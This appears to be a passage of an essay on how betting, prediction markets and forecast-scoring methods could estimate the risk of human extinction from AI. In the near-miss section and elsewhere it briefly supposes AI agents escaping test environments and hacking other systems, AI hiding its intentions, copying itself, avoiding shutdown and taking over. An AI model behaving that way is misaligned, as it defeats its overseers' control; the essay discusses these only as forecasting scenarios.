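The 0.734 is the average number of shocks per year. A larger *α* makes big losses rarer, and Pindyck and Wang estimated *α* at 23.17. The formula gives a 57% chance of a loss of at least 15% within fifty years. Hanson applied it to much larger disasters. He calculated a 1.6 in 100,000 chance that a shock would destroy more than half of all capital within two centuries, and a 1 in 100 trillion chance that one would destroy 80% or more.

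These tiny numbers depend heavily on *α*. Other economists had estimated values as low as 6.27 from historical falls in consumption and output. With that figure, Hanson found an 85% chance of losing half of all capital within two centuries, over 50,000 times his first estimate. The chance of losing at least 95% was still only one in a million.

Hanson acknowledged that speculators wouldn't price extinction, because it would destroy them and their assets. But he asked how likely extinction could be if there was almost no chance of losing 95% of capital. He also challenged anyone who disagreed to buy options that pay off in huge disasters. Cowen later made a similar challenge to AI pessimists.

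His argument works best for disasters that are larger versions of familiar ones. As he noted, the formula assumes that the largest shocks follow the same pattern as the small ones, and a model fitted to ordinary losses of about 4% contains no information about a new technology that might kill everyone at once. AI could also kill people without destroying much capital. If factories and data centres kept running after everyone died, even a correct estimate of the chance of losing 95% of capital would not be an upper bound on the chance of extinction.

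## Bets on events that would come before extinction

Interest rates and share prices move for too many reasons to reveal much about extinction, so some people have designed proxy bets to learn about the risk. These bets pay on something that people could live to see, such as a treaty or a sudden economic boom. The winner can collect, so both sides have a reason to take the odds seriously. But an observer still has to work out what the proxy implies about extinction, and most of the proposals have problems at that step.

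### Hanson's refuge tickets

Hanson's refuge tickets would give the holder a place in a shelter on a set date, and people could trade them for years beforehand. *Refuge Markets* describes a shelter that would always house eighty people: forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. Ticket holders would take the amateur places. Staff would keep the shelter locked against pandemics, opening it every six months for supplies and new residents.

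In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson thought a $2 million shelter could hold 36 people for four years, with air, water, food and power, for less than $14,000 per person per year. Each refuge would have a matching resort, such as a cheap airport hotel with the shelter dug underneath. The resort would offer the same plain standard of living but little protection. Ticket holders would report to the resort, and staff would take them to the refuge. Experts would decide when a disaster was bad enough to seal the doors, and whoever was inside would stay until the experts reopened them.

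Resort tickets are there for comparison. A refuge ticket might become more expensive because people are richer or interest rates have fallen, but either change should raise the price of a resort ticket in the same proportion. Hanson therefore proposed a subsidised market in which people swap one kind of ticket for the other. The number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket would measure the danger.

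Suppose a resort ticket for a week in 2030 costs $300 and a refuge ticket for the same week costs $360, or 1.2 times as much. If interest rates fall and both prices rise by 10%, to $330 and $396, the ratio is still 1.2. If the refuge ticket then rises to $495 and the resort ticket stays at $330, the ratio rises to 1.5. The premium for protection has gone from 0.2 resort tickets to 0.5, so traders seem to think a disaster that week is two and a half times as likely as before.

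The ratio is better at showing changes in the risk than its level. Getting a probability from the original $60 difference requires knowing what a place in the refuge would be worth during a disaster. If it would be worth $300,000, the difference implies a 0.02% chance of a disaster that week, or about 1% a year. If it would be worth $30,000, the difference implies about 10% a year. One of Hanson's readers made a similar objection, that a ticket is an option on the end of the world "plus a lot of other stuff".

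Hanson thought the tickets would be most useful for comparing policies. His example was geoengineering, or deliberate interference with the climate. A sponsor could issue some tickets that were valid only if a geoengineering programme had begun by a certain date, and others that were valid only if it hadn't. The same method could compare a future with a pause in AI development to one without. The prices in this table are also invented:

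| Tickets valid only if | Resort ticket | Refuge ticket | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a pause | $120 | $132 | 1.1 |
| There is no pause | $180 | $270 | 1.5 |

An unconditional resort ticket costs $300, so traders put the chance of a pause at 40%. The premium for protection is five times as large without a pause, which suggests they think a disaster is five times as likely without one. But governments might agree to a pause only after a terrifying incident. The ratio with a pause could then be high because of whatever caused the incident, and the pause would look dangerous even if it helped.

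### Whether the tickets would work for AI

A reader of Hanson's first post expected whoever was in power to confiscate the tickets in a real emergency. Hanson later responded to this kind of worry by arguing that the prices would be useful as long as there was a substantial chance that someone would honour the tickets. He added that distrust would distort a comparison of two policies only if traders thought one of them made confiscation more likely, and asked which policies could plausibly do that.

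A pause in AI development might make traders trust the tickets less if a government enforced it with emergency powers over private property. Suppose a disaster is equally likely with or without the pause, and the ratio would be 1.5 in both cases if everyone trusted the tickets. If traders think there is an 80% chance that officials would seize the refuge in a disaster during a pause, the ratio with a pause falls to 1.1. These ratios match those in the table, even though the pause has not reduced the danger.

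Ticket holders might also fail to reach the refuge in time. Hanson proposes selling several tickets for each place, in order of priority, and adding up their prices. The total should depend less on whether any one holder turns up.

A more serious problem is that a refuge doesn't help against every threat. Beckstead (2015) concluded that many proposed global catastrophes would do too much or too little damage for refuges to matter. Fox, in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, adds that the holder needs enough warning to reach the refuge. If traders expected a superintelligence to kill people in the refuge as easily as people in the resort, the ratio would be 1, just as if they saw no danger.

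The ratio could fall as people became more frightened. Suppose it is 1.5 because traders expect terrorists to use AI to design a virus, which a sealed shelter would keep out. New research then convinces them that an AI would take over first and kill everyone, including people in shelters. They would stop paying extra for the refuge, the ratio would fall, and a policymaker watching it would think the danger had passed.

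### Betting on near misses

Armstrong's *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* proposes markets in near misses that wouldn't depend on shelters. People could bet on a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, on conventional wars involving nuclear powers, and on the rate of nuclear or biotech accidents. Because people survive these events and can bet on them again, those who underestimate the danger lose money, as do those who exaggerate it.

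For example, a contract might pay $10 for each serious AI incident in a year. If there are nine, a sceptic who expected four and sold the contract for $40 pays out $90 and loses $50. A pessimist who expected fifteen and bought it for $150 gets back $90 and loses $60. Both can revise their estimates before trading next year's contract.

A near miss is harder to define for AI. One candidate is an AI agent that escapes a test environment and breaks into another company's computers without being told to. Some people would see this as an early version of the takeover they fear, and others as an ordinary security failure that could never have killed anyone. The count would also depend on how many agents were running. If incidents rose from five a year to twenty while the number of agents grew tenfold, the rate per agent would have fallen by 60%. A company could also keep quiet about an incident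 it discovered in its own systems, and its employees might have bet on a low total.

For meteors, a good forecast of near misses also gives a forecast of impacts. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so roughly one in 3,600 objects that pass within that distance at random should hit the Earth, or somewhat more because the Earth's gravity pulls some of them in. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI, and it probably wouldn't stay the same for long. An incident that scares companies into improving their security makes the next one less likely, while a more capable model could make each escape far more dangerous. If an AI is hiding its intentions, as some pessimists expect, the number of incidents might even fall just before the worst one.

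Scrooge McDuck has offered play-money markets on deaths caused by AI that fall short of extinction, and argues that they are much less biased than extinction markets. That seems right, because survivors could settle them. Deaths are also closer to the real concern than a count of security breaches. But anyone who used these markets' prices to estimate the risk of extinction would have to assume that the largest disasters follow the pattern of the smaller ones, the same assumption that weakened Hanson's calculation from losses of capital.

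### Betting on moratoria and treaties

In 2026 Simon Lermen proposed that pessimists bet on policies that would make people safer from AI. A pessimist might bet that the United States will impose a moratorium on data centres before 2030, or that it will sign a meaningful agreement with China on the most advanced AI. Lermen argues that money is worth more to the pessimist if the policy passes, because she then expects to live long enough to spend it.

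Suppose she gives a moratorium an 8% chance of passing. She thinks humanity has an 80% chance of surviving long enough for her to use her savings if it passes, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes is then worth about 26 cents to her, because most of her losses would come in futures where she wouldn't live to use the money. Someone who also gave the moratorium an 8% chance but didn't fear AI would sell her the contract for anything above 8 cents, so the two should be able to trade easily.

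An observer who knew about her 8% could infer something about her view of extinction from her willingness to pay 26 cents. The odds corresponding to 26% are four times those corresponding to 8%, so she must think survival is four times as likely with the moratorium as without it. Those chances could be 80% and 20%, or 40% and 10%. Survival with the moratorium can't be more than 100% likely, so she must put survival without it at 25% or less, and extinction at 75% or more. This is a much stronger conclusion than a single prepaid bet usually allows. But the observer has to take her word for the 8%, and if many pessimists buy the contract, its price stops being a good forecast of what Congress will do.

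The calculation also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in every future she survives. Someone replied to Lermen that money may be worth most if decent policies pass or narrowly fail, because there would still be useful work to fund. On this view, excellent policies would end the danger and leave little to pay for, while if nothing came close to passing, everyone would be doomed and money wouldn't help. Lermen had been thinking of money for personal spending, but the reply was about money for reducing the risk, which is what Colbourn wanted from his bets.

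On this view, a pessimist may not know which side to take. Suppose a campaigner for a moratorium gives it a 20% chance of passing, a 30% chance of narrowly failing and a 50% chance of getting nowhere. A dollar is worth 1 to her if it passes, 3 if it narrowly fails and nothing if it gets nowhere. A contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes is then worth 18 cents to her, so at a price of 20 cents she should bet against it passing. If a dollar is worth only 2 after a narrow failure, the contract is worth 25 cents and she should buy it.

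Her opponent's bet may not reveal anything about extinction either. Lermen notes that an accelerationist who hopes AI will soon let people own galaxies has a reason to bet against a moratorium. Anyone who expects Congress to act slowly also has a reason to make that bet.

Humanity might also survive for reasons unrelated to policy. In the Manifold market on why humanity is still alive in 2035, traders gave 15% to an effective international moratorium, about a third of what they gave to an AI winter. If they are right, a pessimist who wants money if she survives has more reason to bet on AI progress stalling, even if she expects it to continue.

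### Betting on economic growth

The same reasoning affects bets on how much AI will speed up economic growth. In the 2026 wager, MacAskill staked $10,000 on rapid growth and Moll staked $40,000 against him. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against them. Tabarrok wrote in *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he didn't think either side was talking nonsense but would side with Moll.

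Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill's side wins as soon as official figures show American output per person at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier, so an ordinary recovery doesn't count. If output per person fell by 15% in a recession and then returned to its old level within a year, it would have grown by nearly 18%, but Moll's side wouldn't owe anything. No third party holds the stakes, so each winner has to trust the loser to pay.

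Someone who fears extinction has a reason to avoid MacAskill's side of such a bet. Suppose she thinks rapid growth is 30% likely and that, if it happens, AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone before she can spend her winnings. At these odds she would pay 20 cents for a contract worth only about 18 cents to her. She should refuse, and might even bet against growth, although she thinks it is more likely than the odds imply. An observer might wrongly conclude that she doubts AI will have much effect. MacAskill partly avoids the problem because his winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, which could find the money especially useful during a boom.

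His side could also win because of a catastrophe. The terms divide output by the number of human beings, so if AI killed a third of Americans and total output stayed the same, output per person would rise by half. Moll and Ho would owe the money if they were alive and officials were still publishing the figures.

Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that Karnofsky wins in the event of either an economic boom or a disaster. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will transform the world economy but is undecided whether the results will be good or bad. He wins $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling by 2044 would take average growth of about 7% a year.

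The odds imply a 17% chance that one or the other happens. Someone could accept them believing that a boom was 16% likely and a collapse 1% likely, or the reverse. Extinction wouldn't pay, because the stakes are void if either man dies. The three backup judges who would then have to name an official winner couldn't do so, because extinction would kill them as well.

Caplan judges the bet while he is alive. The wording gives Karnofsky some protection, since he wins if Caplan finds it merely plausible that output passed either limit. Caplan also promises to count production that official statistics miss. Karnofsky's example of this is misaligned AI systems making huge amounts of stuff for their own purposes, without helping or attacking anyone. Many pessimists would see these systems as extremely dangerous, but in this bet their output would count the same as an ordinary boom.

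### The Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano found a disagreement that was much quicker to settle. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more. They staked reputation instead of money. Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won gold, because he had thought it twice as likely. If none did, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, since 92% is only slightly more than 84%.

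Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (July 2025) reported that models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both reached gold-medal level, although only Google had officially entered. The play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolved to yes after Christiano confirmed the result. Even this bet had loose terms. Christiano noted on the market's page that Yudkowsky had spoken of what would be possible by the end of 2025, while his own 8% estimate was for an AI built before the contest.

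Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI becomes far more capable very suddenly, from 30% to 50%. He gave no figure for extinction and thought the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

The medals may not have been much of a surprise when they came. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that AI systems had already been performing at about that level. One reader of Christiano's post commented that they had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a cash bet on nearly the same question. The two bettors discussed how to turn winning into "people actually updating".

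### How far a settled bet should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives an answer, if people can agree on what to put into it. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds of extinction = old odds × (chance of the event if extinction is coming) / (chance of the event if it isn't)

Suppose a woman thinks extinction from AI has a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. She also thinks rapid growth has a 50% chance of happening first if AI is going to kill everyone, and a 45% chance if it isn't. If the growth happens, she should multiply her odds by 50/45, which raises her estimate to 11%. If it doesn't, she should multiply them by 50/55, which lowers it to 9.2%. About 21 independent events like this would all have to happen to move her from 10% to 50%.

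The rule also helps an outsider decide whom to trust. Suppose he gives equal weight to two forecasters, one of whom puts extinction at 60% and the other at 10%, so his own estimate is 35%. The first gave an AI a 16% chance of winning gold at the maths Olympiad, and the second gave it 8%. If an AI wins gold, he should give the first forecaster twice as much weight as the second, which raises his estimate to 43%. Christiano originally suggested this doubling for himself and Yudkowsky, but he stopped recommending it because neither of them had thought carefully about the Olympiad. A commenter suggested giving the winner only 1.05 times as much weight, which would raise the outsider's estimate to about 36%.

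People who disagree about extinction often expect similar things to happen first. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an eight-week study in 2023 of 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The study counted extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, as an existential catastrophe. By the end, the worried group's median probability of AI causing one by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Yet both groups expected AI to outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The worried group gave this a probability of 88% and the sceptics 90%, so a bet on it would hardly help an outsider tell which group is right about extinction.

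The researchers asked both groups to look for questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, that would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress seemed to be weaker tests, which suggests that growth bets and maths medals are poor evidence about extinction.

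The sceptics generally weren't persuaded by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. That favours Armstrong's near misses, but even a very good question might not change a sceptic's mind by much. In the researchers' example of such a question, a sceptic who initially puts the risk at 1% and thinks an event is 20% likely would go up to about 3.4% if it happened and down to 0.4% if it didn't.

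An event that would change someone's mind completely can still be a poor choice for a bet if it almost certainly won't happen. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure the value of a question by how much its answer should reduce uncertainty on average:

value = *H*(*p*) − *q* × *H*(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) × *H*(*p*₀)

Here *p* is the current probability of the main event, *q* is the probability that the answer to the question is yes, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities of the main event after a yes and a no, respectively. The function *H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂ (1 − *x*) measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when the probability is 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain.

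The woman who puts extinction at 10% would raise her estimate to 60% if a certain treaty were violated, but that has only a 1% chance of happening. She would raise it to 20% if a test gave a certain result, which has a one-in-three chance of happening, and lower it to 5% if it didn't. Learning whether the treaty was violated would give her 0.011 bits of information about extinction, and learning the test result would give her 0.037, so she should prefer to bet on the test. Knowing whether extinction was coming would give her 0.47 bits.

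Good questions are hard to find even for ordinary events. Dai and colleagues had eight language models propose questions for 293 prediction-market contracts, and the strongest models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing.

### Betting on what people will believe later

In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, both groups would learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds about the risk. The researchers think participants would more likely take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of surprising new information than simply defer to their friends.

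Fox had earlier proposed betting on how people will bet in the future, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. He had seen the difficulty of betting on the event itself in his bet with Hanson. Hanson wins if the first artificial general intelligence to dominate humans is an emulation of human brains, and Fox wins if it is some other kind. The stake is the value, when the bet is settled, of $3,000 invested in an American share fund, and the bet is void if its terms no longer make much sense. One suggestion for settling such questions sooner was to name 20 young people whose judgement the bettors respect and ask them in 2040 which kind they expect to come first.

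Fox also suggested bets on milestones, such as Congress discussing an intelligence explosion (the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself). He admitted that earlier milestones, such as the budget of Yudkowsky's institute passing $500,000, had been weak evidence for the institute's ideas.

A contract might pay $1 for each percentage point in the median probability of extinction that AI researchers give in a future survey. If the latest median is 10% and the contract trades at $15, traders expect researchers to become more worried. Either optimists or pessimists could lose money on this within a few years. But researchers who expected to believe 15% after seeing more evidence should already believe it, so the gap would need another explanation. Traders might know something that the researchers don't, or they might expect something other than evidence, such as a frightening film, to influence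 the researchers' answers.

The survey also can't take place if everyone is dead, so the price would leave out the futures in which the researchers had been most wrong. A trader might think that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone before the survey, and that if it doesn't, researchers will become less worried and answer 5%. She would pay no more than $5 for the contract.

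## Scoring forecasts without waiting for the outcome

A sponsor who wants to know how likely extinction is can pay people directly for their forecasts instead of arranging bets. Researchers have worked out ways to do this without ever learning whether the forecasts were right. These schemes pay each forecaster for agreeing with someone else, such as another team, a later trader or a panel of survivors.

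### Why an ordinary scoring rule fails

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster can collect whatever happens. Suppose a sponsor takes the rule given earlier for accident forecasts and uses it to pay a woman for *q*, her estimate of the chance of extinction by 2040:

- if humanity survives, she gets $100 × (1 − *q*²)
- if humanity dies out, the sponsor owes her $100 × (1 − (1 − *q*)²), but nobody is alive to pay or be paid

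Suppose a forecaster thinks extinction is 20% likely. If she could collect whether or not people survived, she would expect $84 for saying 20% and $80 for saying 0%, so she should be honest. But she can collect only if people survive, and then saying 20% earns her $96 and saying 0% earns her $100, so she should say 0% whatever she believes.

The sponsor could copy the prepaid bet by paying the second amount now and settling the difference later if people are alive. But the woman's forecast would then depend on her interest rate *r* as well as on *p*, the probability she really gives to extinction within *T* years. She would do best to report 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*)^*T*. With a deadline 74 years away and a rate of 2%, someone who thinks extinction is 3% likely should report 78%, because reporting a high figure gets her money now in exchange for a debt due in 2100.

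### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, avoid the missing outcome by having forecasters predict each other. Their method has four steps:

1. Recruit people with strong forecasting records.
2. Divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
3. Ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other team.
4. Pay each person more the closer she comes to that median.

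The sponsor can pay everyone as soon as both teams have finished. If a forecaster expects the other team to look hard for the truth, her best guess at their answer is the one she would reach by looking hard herself. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, a choice people make when they can't communicate because they expect others to make it too.

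But forecasters could also agree on an answer that takes little work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize.

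The paper rules out the lazy answers by assuming that Anna always works hard, that Bob and Charlie know someone does, and that the prize is worth the effort. It also assumes that everyone who works hard expects others who work hard to reach the same answer. This last assumption is doubtful for extinction, because people who have studied AI risk for years still disagree enormously. Anna's careful answer might be 1% or 50%, and Bob would predict it better by finding out what sort of person she is than by studying AI.

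A forecaster may also ignore something she knows if she thinks the other team doesn't know it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Large teams wouldn't help with a secret test result at an AI company, because outsiders can't find it.

Small probabilities cause a further problem if the prize depends on squared differences. Suppose a forecaster can earn up to $100 and the other team's median for extinction is 3%. If she says 0.38%, she loses about 7 cents, so she has almost no financial reason to work out whether the median is closer to 0.38% or 3%. A logarithmic rule on the same scale would cost her about $3.60.

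### How it compared with ordinary scoring

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities that would be known by the end of that month, including the oil price, Covid deaths in India and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. In the first, $100 prizes went to the five people closest to the real outcomes. In the second, the prizes went to the five closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters, people who had been exceptionally accurate in an earlier tournament. In the third, the researchers drew the winners by lot.

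The table shows each group's typical error. Zero is the average error of the people whose prizes depended on luck, and lower numbers mean greater accuracy.

| Group | Error of central forecasts | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lot | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The superforecaster panel | −0.87 | −0.82 |

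People who tried to match the panel were about as accurate in their central forecasts as people who tried to match reality. They did slightly worse than the second group when the researchers also counted how well people judged the range of possible values. Both groups clearly beat the group with no incentive to be accurate.

This is good evidence that people work as hard to predict a reliable panel's forecasts as to predict the outcomes themselves. But the panel's own prizes depended on the real outcomes, and its members had already shown skill on similar questions. Nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, and a panel on extinction couldn't be paid for getting the outcome right.

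### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring on extinction in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on particular threats. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say.

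The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, about an eighth as high. The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they reflect opinion in 2022. The institute's 2026 panel gave newer figures, but for AI killing a tenth of humanity rather than for extinction.

The organisers had hoped that the groups would persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much. One participant who had put the probability of human extinction from AI at 22% wrote afterwards that the results hardly affected his view.

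Part of the disagreement was about whether very capable AI would arrive. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters raised their median from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. But that was only a third of the figure the experts gave without making that assumption.

Some participants also complained about the quality of the discussion. A superforecaster thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions and that many of his colleagues had dismissed recent progress in AI as hype. Another participant recalled a team member who said humanity could die out only if God decided to end the world. A few such people wouldn't change a median much, but reciprocal scoring depends on forecasters expecting the others to make a serious effort.

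The Forecasting Research Institute found that the people who were best at predicting others' views tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate for AI extinction was 0.088%. This may mean that better forecasters see less danger, but a person could predict other people's opinions well while knowing little about AI.

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what had happened. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the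 experts had given 8.6%.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that scores forecasts without using the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with what she knows and enters a new probability. After each forecast, there is a small fixed chance that the market closes. The final forecast then takes the place of the outcome in the scoring, on the theory that the last trader has learned from everyone before her.

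The market pays each earlier trader for moving the forecast towards the final one:

payment = *r* × ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))

Here *q*₀ is the forecast she found, *q* is the one she entered and *r* is the final one. Suppose the unit of payment is $1,000 and she moves the forecast for extinction from 5% to 10%. If the market closes at 12%, she earns $36. If it closes at 4%, she loses $24.

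A trader near the end could cheat by exaggerating her forecast, because the final trader would take it seriously and move the same way. The last *k* traders therefore get a flat fee. Each earlier trader has at least *k* − 1 others between her and the final trader, and if *k* is large enough, the information from those traders outweighs any exaggeration.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, which means that nobody can expect to gain by lying if she believes that everyone else is honest. Apart from a large enough *k*, the proof needs five conditions:

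- Traders are rational, want only to maximise their expected winnings, and know this about each other.
- They all start with the same beliefs and differ only because they later receive different information.
- Different information always leads to a different probability, so later traders can work out what earlier ones knew.
- One trader's information is unrelated to another's, except through the outcome itself.
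- Every trader's information has at least some minimum value, and none of it is close to conclusive.

The second and fourth conditions are hard to believe for extinction. Aumann proved that people who start with the same beliefs can't knowingly end up with different estimates, however different their information. The tournament's two groups spent months hearing each other's arguments and still differed by a factor of eight, which suggests they didn't start with the same beliefs. Many people who worry about AI have also read the same few books and essays, so their information is far from independent, and the last trader might have seen a hundred forecasts that all came from one argument.

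Weak evidence also makes the market impractical. Suppose each trader gets a clue that points the right way 80% of the time. By a formula in the paper, 21 further clues are enough to guarantee that the final forecast a trader expects is within one percentage point of her own belief. If the clues are right only 55% of the time, the guarantee takes 461. The market would have to pay a flat fee to each of those 461 traders, who would number more than half of all the people who have traded on Manifold's question about AI extinction by 2100.

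Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If every trader entered 5% regardless of what they knew, none could gain by entering something else. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this less plausible because those traders would earn nothing, while honest ones could expect to make money.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical, and compares such a market to a bubble in an asset with no underlying value. It also discusses an apparent success, a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The organisers settled it on the final prices because the replications were taking too long, and the prices turned out to be right 75% of the time. But the traders had expected the replications to settle their bets, so the case provides no evidence about how people trade when they know only later opinions count. Srinivasan and colleagues agree that their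 design still needs testing.

### Letting survivors judge

A sponsor could also wait until 2100 and ask a panel of people alive then how large the risk of extinction had been. The sponsor would then pay the forecasters, or their heirs, according to how close their forecasts were to the panel's answer. One of the Manifold markets described earlier works like this. The panel would know far more than anyone does now, including how the AI systems worked and how often they nearly escaped control.

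But the panel would also know that humanity survived, and this hindsight would probably lead it to underestimate the danger.

Even a panel with perfect judgement would give forecasters a reason to underreport the risk, because no panel meets in the futures where everyone died. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be very dangerous, with a 50% risk of extinction, or fairly safe, with a 1% risk. The overall risk is 25.5%. Half of the dangerous futures end in extinction before the panel can meet, so only about a third of the panels that do meet are in dangerous futures. Those panels correctly put the risk at 50% and the rest correctly put it at 1%, so the average panel estimate is 17%. A forecaster who wants to match the panel should therefore report 17%, even though she believes the risk is 25.5%.

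In principle, the sponsor could correct this by raising the stakes whenever the panel judges that the risk was high. If the panel says 50%, she doubles all the payments, because half of the futures with that risk have no panel. The forecaster's best answer is then 25.5% again. But hindsight would make this correction inadequate. If every panel halved its estimate because it knew that people had survived, the forecaster's best answer would be about 10%, even with the higher stakes.

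Choosing an earlier date, such as 2030, would shorten the wait but leave both biases in place.

### Errors that everyone shares

A sponsor who pays people for agreeing with a group can learn what the group knows but cannot correct a mistake that the whole group makes. In Karger and colleagues' second study of reciprocal scoring, for example, two teams of accomplished forecasters were asked in August 2020 how various policies would affect American deaths from Covid. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

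They also forecast total deaths, and their median forecasts of 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021 were too low. The country reported nearly 379,000 deaths in 2020 and about 317,000 in just the first nine months of 2021. The forecasters don't seem to have been gaming the rules, since 12 of the 19 who completed a survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the rest said they had departed from it only a little. But someone who correctly expected 379,000 deaths would have earned more by predicting the other team's lower figure.

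The official Covid count eventually revealed the mistake, but the same mistake about extinction could go uncorrected until the deadline. Each new round of forecasters would have a reason to repeat it.

Shared errors can also come from the way a sponsor asks the question. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%. One reader of the results suggested that the experts had been reluctant to stray far from that number. Members of the public were even easier to influence. Their median estimate of extinction risk ranged from 5% to 1 in 15 million depending on how the researchers asked. Knowing the wording of the question would have helped a forecaster predict the public's answer more than knowing about the danger.

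The choice of group matters just as much. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A perfectly accurate reciprocal forecaster would say 3% if paid to match the AI experts and 0.38% if paid to match the superforecasters, so the sponsor would still have to decide which group to believe.

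### Choosing whom to agree with

Defenders of these methods reply that a sponsor can use early questions to choose the group's members. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, want reciprocal scores to supplement ordinary accuracy scores. People would qualify by accurately forecasting events that everyone can check, and the sponsor would then ask them about extinction.

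There is some evidence that agreement and accuracy are correlated on ordinary questions. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* found that scoring people by how similar their forecasts were to their peers' gave a valid, reliable and immediate estimate of forecasting talent. Researchers are also looking for questions relevant to AI risk that resolve early. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and gathered 75 questions whose answers would change people's views.

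The tournament's early results don't support the defenders' reply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports almost no correlation between how accurate people had been on the 38 questions and how likely they thought extinction was. A sponsor who kept only the most accurate quarter of participants would still have had to choose between high and low estimates. Thirty-eight questions is a small number, though, and many had nothing to do with AI.

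A good record on such questions may even reflect a skill that doesn't help in estimating extinction risk. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple algorithm that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Any group chosen by accuracy would have included the algorithm, although it would put the risk of extinction at zero.

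Using only the questions about AI would favour the experts. On four tests of AI progress, they had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, while the superforecasters had given them 9.7%. Suppose an outsider starts by trusting the two groups equally, so that her estimate of extinction by 2100 is 1.7%. But reweighting the groups by the probabilities they gave the Olympiad result, as in the earlier example with two forecasters, raises her estimate to only 2.4%. However often the experts forecast better, this method can't take her above their estimate of 3%. If the real risk is 0.01% or 30%, both groups are wrong, and she can't discover that by choosing between them.

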